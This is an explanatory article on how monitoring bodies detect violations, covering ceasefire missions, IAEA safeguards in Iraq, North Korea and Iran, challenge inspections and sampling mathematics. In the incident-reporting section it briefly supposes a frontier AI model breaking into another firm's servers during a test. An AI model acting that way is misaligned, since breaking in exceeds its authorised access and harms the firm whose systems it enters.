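# How monitoring and incident-reporting bodies detect violations: access, reporting channels and follow-through

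## What monitoring and incident-reporting bodies do

A monitoring body checks whether parties keep to an agreement or a rule. Armies under a ceasefire, states that have renounced nuclear weapons and companies that run dangerous technology all make promises that outsiders cannot easily check, and the people who know most about a breach often have the most reason to keep quiet about it. According to *IAEA Safeguards*, a booklet by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1983), agreements between states used to rest chiefly on good faith. That began to change in the early 1950s, when governments that exported nuclear equipment started writing checks on its use into their supply agreements.

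### Three kinds of body

Ceasefire missions send people to observe conditions on the ground. In March 2014 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security organisation of 57 states, sent a Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine, with a mandate from its governing council to gather information on the security situation and "establish and report facts". War then broke out in the east of the country, and the mission began monitoring the ceasefires there. It grew from 100 monitors to almost 1,500, on both sides of a front line about 500 km long (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, *Ceasefire monitoring*, 2021). The monitors patrolled, and used cameras, acoustic sensors, drones and satellite images in places they could not safely reach. Such monitors report incidents but do not punish anyone. They leave another body to decide which incidents count as violations,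 because their safety, and that of the people who talk to them, often depends on their seeming neutral.

Arms inspectors start from a state's own declaration. Under a safeguards agreement, a state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and how the plants that use it are designed. Inspectors then compare the state's records with what they find, take samples, and use cameras and seals to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals. The method suits nuclear material unusually well because inspectors can detect and measure most of it accurately. The IAEA pointed out in 1983 that this is much harder with conventional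 explosives, poison gases or bacteria.

A regulator that collects incident reports may never send anyone to inspect the company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. A specific event triggers the report, information goes only from the company to the authority, and the law usually requires the company to send it. For example, a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, might find that one of its models broke into another firm's servers during a test. If the law lists such a break-in as reportable, the developer must notify the authority within a set time. The regulator depends on the company's own staff to notice the event, recognise that it is above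 the reporting threshold and report it truthfully.

### From a violation to a consequence

Suppose that soldiers fire a mortar across a ceasefire line at night. Five things have to happen before anyone pays a price for it.

1. Someone observes the shot or reports it. An acoustic sensor picks up the blast, or a villager telephones the mission.
2. The mission verifies the report, which means checking it against independent evidence. A patrol drives out in the morning and finds a fresh crater.
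3. An investigator attributes the shot to one side, from the angle of the crater and the fragments in it.
4. A body with the authority to do so judges the shot. A joint commission, say, decides that it broke the agreement and was not permitted self-defence.
5. Someone acts on the judgment: a government disciplines the commander, or other states withhold aid or impose sanctions.

Different people or bodies often carry out these steps. At the IAEA, inspectors observe and verify, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, the Board judges compliance, and other states take most of the action in response.

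Now give each link an invented probability. Observers notice 60% of violations and can confirm 70% of those they notice. Investigators name the culprit in 80% of the confirmed cases. The judging body rules against the culprit in half of those, and 30% of the rulings lead to action. The chance that a violation has a consequence is then

$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.0504,$$

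or about 5%. None of the five numbers looks hopeless, and still nineteen violations in twenty cost the violator nothing. Perfect observation, with the other links unchanged, would raise the figure only to 8.4%. Perfect action on rulings would raise it to 16.8%. More sensors buy little where rulings have no effect.

The multiplication is exact if each rate is calculated only from cases that passed every earlier link. Analysts rarely have such rates and are more likely to have an overall rate for each link. Multiplying overall rates gives the right answer only if the links are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

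Real links are not independent. Half of all violations might happen in open districts, where the five probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and half in closed districts, where they are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The average for each link would be the same as in the original example, but about 26% of violations in the open districts would have a consequence, against 0.3% in the closed ones, and the overall share would be nearly 13% instead of 5%. This higher average offers little reassurance, because anyone who can choose where to break the rules will do it in a closed district, where the risk of a consequence is about one in three hundred.

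Weak links cluster like this because one party can often influence several of them. The mission in Ukraine depended on the consensus of all 57 OSCE states, including Russia and Ukraine. According to Interfax's *OSCE decides to shut down Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (2022), the organisation closed it after its members failed to agree on an extension on 31 March 2022, five weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion. When the mandate ended, the mission lost its authority to observe, verify and report.

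The links also affect one another over time. Witnesses who see that rulings lead nowhere have less reason to come forward. But practitioners told Buchanan and colleagues that an emphasis on punishing transgressions can make the parties defensive and weaken their commitment to the ceasefire, so a reform that strengthens the fifth link may weaken the first.

Two common complaints about monitoring bodies concern different parts of this chain. Limited access weakens the first three links because the body cannot reach the places, people, records or data it needs to notice an event, confirm it or trace it to someone. In a current case, Iran's government replied to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in February 2026 that, after attacks on the country and under continuing threats, normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency passed the reply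 on to its Board (IAEA, 2026).

Follow-through is limited when violations are known but little is done about them. Buchanan and colleagues report that in South Sudan even serious violations had no meaningful consequences, and monitoring appeared to do little to change the pattern of violence. The Board of Peace, which oversees the ceasefire in Gaza, was in a similar position in November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza, Warning Of Ceasefire Collapse* (2026), the board described failures by both Israel and Hamas to the UN Security Council, but could only appeal to the parties and the Council in response.

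Under the IAEA's rules, a state that keeps refusing inspectors can face sanctions even if nobody has found evidence that it diverted material. The Director General must tell the Board when the agency suspects diversion, and also when it is unable to verify that none has taken place, for instance because of such refusals. If the Board agrees, it may use any of the sanctions in the agency's statute. The agency had made such a report to the Board twice by 1983, and both cases were later resolved.

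### Four meanings of "effective"

People who argue over whether a monitoring body works often have different jobs in mind.

The most literal job is detecting violations, and the IAEA sets numerical goals for this. Its inspectors should discover in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, which the agency put in 1983 at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, about what a state needs to make one explosive device. Planners also set a detection probability (the chance of noticing a diversion if there is one) and a false-alarm probability. The agency conceded that these values depend on policy as well as physics.

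Deterrence depends on what a would-be violator believes about the whole chain, from detection to sanctions. The IAEA wrote in the same booklet that detection might pose no meaningful risk to a state that expects no effective sanctions. A body with a fearsome reputation can therefore deter violations without ever catching anyone. Detecting many violations, however, may not deter any. The Ukraine mission reported violations daily for years, yet Buchanan and colleagues saw no sign that monitoring had increased compliance, although they add that nobody can know how the violence would have developed without it. Deterrence can also lead a state to look for another route. The IAEA expected that a state afraid of being caught diverting material from an inspected plant might withdraw from the treaty or build a separate set of plants outside inspection.

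Monitoring can reassure states that others are complying, which matters most when nobody is cheating. The IAEA has described itself as an "objective international auditor", whose checks let an honest state prove its honesty to its neighbours. This is useful because distrust between states can itself be a motive to seek nuclear weapons. However, detecting violations does not always build trust. In Ukraine, the parties used the monitors' reports to accuse each other. In Yemen, the office of the UN envoy planned a ceasefire mechanism that would give up much of detection in the hope of building trust. It would help the parties settle incidents between themselves but would not tabulate violations, because poor access and the number of incidents made a tally unfeasible.

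Finally, a body can help people learn from failures, and it may not need to identify a culprit to do so. An engineer who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know what went wrong, and can learn as much from a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Frontier Model Forum separates this purpose from oversight. It would limit mandatory reports to clearly defined, more serious incidents and leave many near misses to voluntary exchange, arguing that companies share less when they fear penalties. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have to file the mandatory reports and so have an interest in keeping the requirements narrow. Still, a regulator that punishes every reported mistake will probably hear of fewer mistakes, and one that collects reports without staff to analyse them will learn little. The Forum also warns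 that setting up a way to receive reports does not replace the capacity to act on them.

### The measurement problem

Judging a body on any of these points is difficult because the number of violations it records depends on both how many took place and what share it noticed. Twenty recorded violations in a month may be all that occurred, or a tenth of two hundred. If the figure drops to ten the next month, the parties may have committed fewer violations, or a checkpoint may have started turning patrols back. A rise is just as ambiguous. The mission in Ukraine multiplied its monitors almost fifteenfold and installed cameras that ran around the clock, and either change would have raised its count even if the fighting had stayed the same.

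A record with no violations can be the hardest to interpret, because a clean report looks the same whether or not the inspection was likely to catch cheating. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and inspectors then visit and find nothing. If the inspection would have caught nine cheats in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would have caught only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%. In 1983 the IAEA could state that it had found no diversion in twenty years of safeguards, and it described Iraq as abiding by its obligations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme there.

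Counts of inspections and seals measure effort, but even thousands of inspections will find nothing if they are in the wrong places. A body's reports are more useful when they distinguish between "we looked and found nothing" and "we could not look properly". For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. It drew none for the other 15 because they still held an old form of agreement, meant for states with very little nuclear material, that gives the agency too little basis for one. The agency also grades the conclusions it draws. According to a June 2026 statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, 75 states had the "broader conclusion", meaning that the agency found no diversion of declared nuclear material and no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Evaluation was still going on for another 63.

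Deterrence is even harder to measure, because a deterred violation leaves nothing to count. Comparing ceasefires with and without monitors helps somewhat. Buchanan and colleagues report that monitored ceasefires last significantly longer, but some of the difference surely arises because monitors normally deploy where the parties already want the ceasefire to hold.

The best tests are cases in which the truth later came out by another route, so the body's reports can be compared with what happened. Iraq is one such case. Syria is another, because the fall of its government in December 2024 gave chemical weapons inspectors new access to sites and people. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, reasons from prominent cases of this kind and finds little evidence that the agency has prevented diversion in time. That is a fair criticism of detection, but it carries less weight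 against deterrence, because a state that considered diverting material and decided against it would never appear among the prominent cases. Violations that are still secret are also missing from the sample, so the known failures may be fewer than the real ones.

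## How inspectors gain access and how they lose it

Inspectors rely on a government's promise to let them into a plant in its country, because they cannot force their way in. The government makes this promise either in a treaty or under pressure from the UN Security Council. Inspectors have guaranteed access if the government cannot lawfully go back on the promise case by case. It can still refuse them entry and wait to see how other states respond.

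### The standard agreement and its blind spot

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency published the model agreement in 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. A state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, but on routine visits inspectors may only read the accounting records and go to "strategic points", places in each declared plant that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance. The agency must give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others. It may make some routine visits unannounced, although it should tell the state, where practicable, roughly when to expect them. Routine inspection of a reactor may take at most two months of one inspector's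 working time a year.

The state can send its own officials along on every visit. It can also reject individual inspectors, in which case the agency proposes others. If repeated rejections impede inspections, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors.

When the agency thinks that routine visits and the state's explanations leave too much unclear, it can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places and information outside the agreed list. The model requires the two sides to consult at once and makes the extra access subject to the state's agreement. A state that refuses can take the dispute to the Board or to arbitration. But the Board can declare the access "essential and urgent", and the state must then comply without waiting for the dispute to end. If it still refuses, the Board can report it to the Security Council.

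This system missed much of Iraq's nuclear work. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors. Iraqi scientists were also working there on ways to enrich uranium, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Prewar estimates put Iraq at least four or five years away from having enough material for a bomb. After the war, David Kay, who had led inspection teams in Iraq, told the US Senate that it had been 12 to 18 months away.

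The declared fuel was all present each time the inspectors counted it, so the checks had worked as designed. But after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel and build a bomb with it before anyone could respond. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 ended the plan.

### North Korea refuses

The IAEA first responded to Iraq by using the powers it already had. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that special inspections could extend to undeclared sites. Romania's new government invited one that year to clarify work done under the old regime. North Korea was the first state unwilling to accept one.

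North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear centre suggested that it had done so several times over several years, and so had left some plutonium out of the declaration. American satellite photographs showed two sites nearby that looked like disguised waste stores. Testing waste from those sites could have shown whether the declaration was accurate, because the waste's composition depends on when and how often a plant has processed fuel.

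In February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The Board backed Blix, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the reactor and put off the special inspection of the waste sites for years, and the agency never carried it out. The deal broke down in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

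Inspectors found the discrepancy through ordinary access. North Korea had let them in and seems to have underestimated what they could learn from a few swabs. The request for a special inspection did not open the sites, but North Korea's refusal turned a technical doubt into a formal finding of breach. The episode also showed that requesting a special inspection amounts to an accusation, and the agency has been reluctant to request one since.

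### Access without an accusation

The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997 as a supplement to the standard agreement, lets inspectors go further without first declaring a suspicion. Asculai (2002), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, traces the protocol largely to the facilities in Iraq that inspectors had missed. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors then have "complementary access" to check that the declaration is complete or to resolve an inconsistency.

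IAEA inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough when they combine the request with an inspection of that site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). Such a rule would have let inspectors at Tuwaitha in 1990 go to the next building. They may also visit places the state has never declared. The agency can name any location, again with 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

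At such a location, the inspectors' basic right is to take environmental samples, such as dust from a wall or soil from a yard. If the state is unable to let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring place or by other means. It can also ask for managed access, in which it hides sensitive items from view while the inspectors do their work. National law may add a further step, as in the United States, where the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* requires the government to first give written notice to whoever owns or runs the place. The agency may not use complementary access to systematically check everything in a declaration.

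The protocol has two larger weaknesses. First, even inspectors who may go anywhere need some idea of where to look, and for a secret plant that information usually comes from outside. For example, an Iranian opposition group disclosed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Second, the protocol is optional. It binds a state only once it is in force, and 141 states had one in force at the end of March 2023 (IAEA, 2023). Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped again in 2021.

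### Iraq under the Security Council, 1991 to 2003

Inspectors have rarely had stronger rights than in Iraq after the 1991 war. The Security Council's ceasefire terms obliged Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this and left the nuclear part to the IAEA. Inspectors could go to any place and see any record at once, without Iraq's agreement. The Council would keep economic sanctions in force until the inspectors were satisfied.

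Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment. That September, officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not return documents about the nuclear weapons programme. In 1992 inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for weeks while Iraq refused to let them search it. Later disputes were over sites that Iraq called sensitive, including the quarters of its security services and the presidential palaces. In 1996 UNSCOM agreed to send only a small team into sensitive sites at first, and in 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, agreed that diplomats would accompany the inspectors to eight presidential sites.

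Even so, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. Some of its best discoveries came from documents. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, unable to explain the surplus, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq hurriedly handed over a huge cache of documents that it said he had hidden on a chicken farm. Kamel told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991, but they could not confirm this.

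In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing its work, then withdrew its staff hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Iraq did not let inspectors back for almost four years.

The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, as an American invasion looked increasingly likely, under a new resolution that removed the special rules for presidential sites. By March 2003 UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, had made about 730 inspections at more than 400 sites. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but it found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which it began destroying. The IAEA reported that it had seen no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Neither body declared Iraq free of banned weapons, and UNMOVIC still had a long list of materials that Iraq could not account for. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began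 two days later.

The Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country for well over a year. Its main report, in 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991, and had given up its plans for biological weapons by about 1996. The group found some old chemical shells but no sign that production had resumed. American intelligence agencies had told their government in October 2002 that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

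So the inspections had achieved more than governments believed. Much of the error goes back to the summer of 1991, when Iraq secretly destroyed weapons it had hidden from the inspectors and kept few records of the destruction. After that, inspectors could never account for all the weapons, and governments assumed that the missing ones still existed. Iraq's behaviour encouraged this assumption, but a ruler who fears a coup has reasons to keep foreigners out of his palaces even if there are no weapons inside. The Survey Group thought that Saddam also wanted Iran to keep believing that he might have the weapons.

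It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the inspectors, because bombing destroyed some plants and sanctions deprived the rest of parts and money. The Survey Group found that Saddam's first aim was to get the sanctions lifted, which he could do only through the inspectors. Their strong access rights may have depended heavily on this link between inspections and sanctions relief.

### Iran since 2021

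Iran has withdrawn access in stages. Under the 2015 deal, which traded limits on its nuclear programme for relief from sanctions, the IAEA could watch places that no standard agreement covers, such as the workshops that make centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost complementary access throughout the country. That month Iran also stopped sending the agency early designs of new plants. The agency regards this as a breach of a duty that Iran can't drop on its own. Among states with significant nuclear activities and a standard agreement, only Iran does not provide these designs, according to the agency's report of 4 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

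For a while the cameras in the workshops kept running, but Iran held the recordings and inspectors could not get to all the cameras. In November 2021 Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, complained that Iran had broken a promise to let inspectors into the centrifuge workshop at Karaj. The Jerusalem Post reports that this kept the agency from restoring surveillance there. In June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment that the agency had installed under the deal, though ordinary inspections of declared nuclear material continued.

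On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but Iran did not carry them out.

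UN sanctions came back in the same month. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 deal, it lifted its earlier sanctions on Iran but made them easy to restore. If any party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no member could use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. The resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), was to lapse in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure that August. Russia and China have disputed its validity.

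Iran then said the Cairo agreement was void, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* recounts, but it formally notified the agency only on 20 November 2025, the day the Board passed another resolution against it. In 2006, Iran had similarly stopped applying the Additional Protocol in the same month the Board voted to report it to the Security Council. Both times, pressure over past violations was followed by a loss of access that inspectors could have used to find new ones. This is a real drawback of acting on a finding, though the Board could have avoided it only by letting Iran ignore its obligations.

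A second war began on 28 February 2026 and interrupted inspections again. In June inspectors got into the Bushehr power station, but they had no access to, or information about, any other declared facility. The same report lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes left undamaged, and only three of them are units at Bushehr, so danger at bombed sites can't fully explain Iran's refusals.

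Iran argues more broadly, as it did in February, that attacks and threats excuse it from normal inspection. The Board answered on 10 June, in a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that Iran cannot suspend its agreement unilaterally. The standard text, the 1972 model, gives Iran some support because it provides for "unusual circumstances" in which a state concludes that it must limit access for longer. But it then requires the state and the agency to make arrangements promptly so that the agency can still do its job. Iran ended the Cairo agreement, which looks like an arrangement of that kind.

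On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), little is likely to come of the referral, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any new measure. The Council did pass a series of sanctions after the 2006 referral.

The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, describes much the same position. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), Grossi wrote that the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. It does not know the location of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. By the agency's yardstick, the 60% material would be enough for about ten explosive devices if Iran enriched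 it further. The agency has also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors were due there the next day, when the attacks began, and that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Libnanews also points out that the agency's inability to rule out diversion is not evidence that Iran diverted material.

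### Why a gap in the record stays open

In Iran, inspectors have lost what they call "continuity of knowledge". They can't weigh every container on every visit, so they weigh each one once, seal it and point a camera at it. That measurement remains valid as long as the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps. If the seal is broken or the recording is interrupted, they have to measure again, and a new measurement cannot recover everything they could have learned from an unbroken record.

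The agency's accounting shows why. At each stocktaking inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, $M$:

$$M = (B + P - R) - E$$

$B$ is the amount at the previous count, $P$ is what the plant has produced or received since, $R$ is what has left it, and $E$ is what the inspectors find now. Suppose they verified 100 kg before a gap. The state's records for the gap show 50 kg produced and nothing removed, and the inspectors then weigh 150 kg, so $M$ is zero. Now suppose the plant actually produced 80 kg, but the state hid 30 kg and recorded only 50 kg. The inspectors still weigh 150 kg, and $M$ is again zero. They could have checked $P$ and $R$ themselves with cameras and seals, but without that equipment they have only the state's figures.

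Inspectors can also test those figures by checking how much uranium the plant used and how much waste it left, both of which would be higher if it made 80 kg rather than 50 kg. This narrows the range of possible amounts, but a state that controlled the plant throughout the gap has had time to make its records consistent.

How much lost knowledge inspectors can recover depends on what they are counting. The 60% uranium in Iran is the more hopeful case, because the agency knows roughly how much there was on 13 June 2025. It had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the other 8 kg from past operations. If Iran showed inspectors all of it, most of the doubt about that stock would go. If Iran showed them 300 kg and said the rest lay under a collapsed tunnel, someone would have to dig to verify it. In February 2026, the agency saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly using the entrance to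 the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored such uranium.

The problem is worse for centrifuges, because since 2021 inspectors have had no independent figure for how many Iran has made. They could count only the machines that Iran showed them. IAEA (2025) states that it will not be possible to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's output and stock of centrifuges and their main parts. A hidden stock of enriched uranium would be far more useful to a state that also had a few hundred uncounted centrifuges.

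When inspectors lose access, they can also lose evidence about earlier years. In 1994 North Korea took about 8,000 fuel rods out of its Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors select and mark rods by their position in the core. Inspectors could still count the rods, but the agency said it had lost the chance to work out from the pattern of burning whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel, and so how much plutonium North Korea might already have separated.

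### Challenge inspection

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, tried to write a right of access that no state could refuse. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, carries out the inspection. Its Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the convention, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters vote of its members. At the IAEA, by contrast, a majority must agree before the agency can press for access.

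The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108, so five days can pass between notice and entry. The inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Chemical traces are hard to remove completely, but small items and documents could disappear. Once inside, the team normally has up to 84 hours.

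The state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can limit what the inspectors learn. It may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. It can let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. Wherever it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation there. For example, if an aircraft factory had a secret radar in one hall, its managers could cover the radar and let an inspector walk around it and swab the floor. The inspector would find out whether anyone had handled nerve agent in the hall without learning much about the radar.

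No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, twenty-eight years after the convention took effect. One explanation is that publicly accusing another government is politically risky, and the accused could respond with a request of its own. Another is that inspectors might find nothing, perhaps because the accused had used five days to remove evidence. That result would help the accused and embarrass the accuser, who might also have had to reveal intelligence to identify the right building. Governments can raise suspicions in less confrontational ways, either privately or through the convention's procedure for asking questions, and some suspicions presumably go no further. Because no state has ever made a request, the first would also look like a grave step, which further discourages states from making one.

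These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't strongly favour any one of them because governments rarely say why they didn't act. Defenders of the procedure reply that it may deter cheating without ever being used. That is possible, but nobody can test it, and after nearly three decades without a request, a would-be violator has little reason to fear one. Both this procedure and the IAEA's special inspection start with an accusation, and both are rarely or never used, whereas inspectors routinely use complementary access, which requires no accusation.

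### The case for keeping inspectors out

States have legitimate reasons to limit what inspectors see. Someone who learns enough about an enrichment plant to check it may also learn how to build one, and a chemical company's process may be a valuable trade secret. The IAEA's rules have allowed for this from the beginning. Under the 1972 model, inspectors may have to study sensitive designs on the state's premises without taking copies. A state can also ask the agency to draw an accounting boundary around a commercially secret step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out but don't see the step itself. Later agreements kept the principle. The preamble to the agency's protocol with the European Atomic Energy Community and its members, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement* (1998), commits the agency to take every precaution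 to protect industrial secrets and to keep its activities to the minimum that effective safeguards require.

Governments that favour strict inspection of others have also worried about being inspected themselves. In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections with almost no right of refusal. It retreated from the idea in 1991, when agreement was near and its officials had considered what foreigners might see at American military sites. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty against biological weapons, partly because of the risk to its biodefence work and its drug companies.

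American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, largely to excuse its obstruction, but the charge turned out to be partly true. The reports damaged UNSCOM's standing with members of the Security Council, and the Council replaced it that December.

Iran now makes the more serious charge that inspection helps its enemies choose targets. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), an account by a partisan Iranian news agency, reports the view that the United States has access to inspectors' information and could use it to plan strikes. It also quotes the reply from the United States, Britain, France and Germany that no technical reason keeps inspectors away from the damaged sites. An American reward of 20 million dollars for information about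 Iran's nuclear work has not eased Iran's suspicion, and Grossi wrote to Iran in November 2026 that his staff would try to protect confidential information. No public evidence proves that inspectors' data guided the bombing. But the June 2025 attack came one day after the Board's finding, and even without proof, an Iranian official may prefer to keep the uranium's location secret.

Refusals are harder to interpret when honest states also have reasons for secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders put the chance that a state is cheating at 10%, and that cheats refuse access 80% of the time. If honest states refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the estimated chance of cheating to 64%. If honest states have good reasons to refuse and do so 60% of the time, it rises only to about 13%. Managed access helps even when inspectors see less than they would like. A state that can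 cover its radar and still prove its innocence has less excuse to refuse, so other governments can infer more from a refusal.

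## How partial access changes the chance of detection

Even with full access, inspectors rarely check everything, because every measurement takes time. They check a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. How much a closed area weakens that conclusion depends mostly on who decides what goes into the area.

### Checking a sample

A hypothetical store holds 100 sealed cans, each of which should contain 1.6 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, can empty five cans without changing the records. Inspectors then pick 20 cans at random and measure them.

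Call the number of cans $N$, the number of falsified ones $d$ and the number that inspectors check $n$. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ different samples they could draw, all equally likely, and $\binom{N-d}{n}$ of those contain only honest cans. The chance of finding at least one falsified can is therefore

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-d}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

With $N=100$, $d=5$ and $n=20$ this becomes

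$$\beta = 1 - \frac{80 \times 79 \times 78 \times 77 \times 76}{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96} \approx 0.68$$

If a thief has emptied five of the 100 cans in a store and inspectors check 20 at random, they miss the theft only when all five empty cans are among the 80 they leave alone. They would discover the theft about two times in three. The chance is this high only because the thief needed five cans. If one had been enough, it would be 20%.

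Planners usually work in the other direction, from the detection probability they want to the number of checks. In its 2022 safeguards glossary the IAEA gives an approximation for this, which in the notation used here (the agency uses $\beta$ for the chance of *missing* a violation) is

$$n = N\left(1-(1-\beta)^{1/d}\right)$$

For the plutonium store, a 90% chance of detection takes 37 cans, a 50% chance takes 13, and a 20% chance takes only five.

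All this assumes that an inspector who measures an empty can will always notice that it is empty. The agency separates the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it. If the instrument detected a falsified can only 80% of the time, 20 checks would reveal the theft 59% of the time instead of 68%.

To avoid detection, a careful thief could take 160 g from each of 50 cans instead of emptying five. A random sample of five cans would then include at least one he had taken from 97% of the time, but the instrument would have to detect that a tenth of the contents was missing. Inspectors therefore take quick, crude measurements of many cans to find empty ones and slow, precise measurements of a few to find small losses.

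### When the violator chooses the hiding place

Suppose the inspectors have access to only 60 of the 100 cans. If the five empty cans are scattered at random through the store, any 20 cans are as likely to include an empty one as any other 20, so checking 20 of the accessible cans still gives a 68% chance of detecting the theft. Checking all 60 would raise that chance to 99%.

If the state can move all five empty cans into the closed part, inspectors have no chance of finding one, however many cans they check in the open part. If it can move only three, checking 20 cans in the open part would find at least one of the remaining two 56% of the time.

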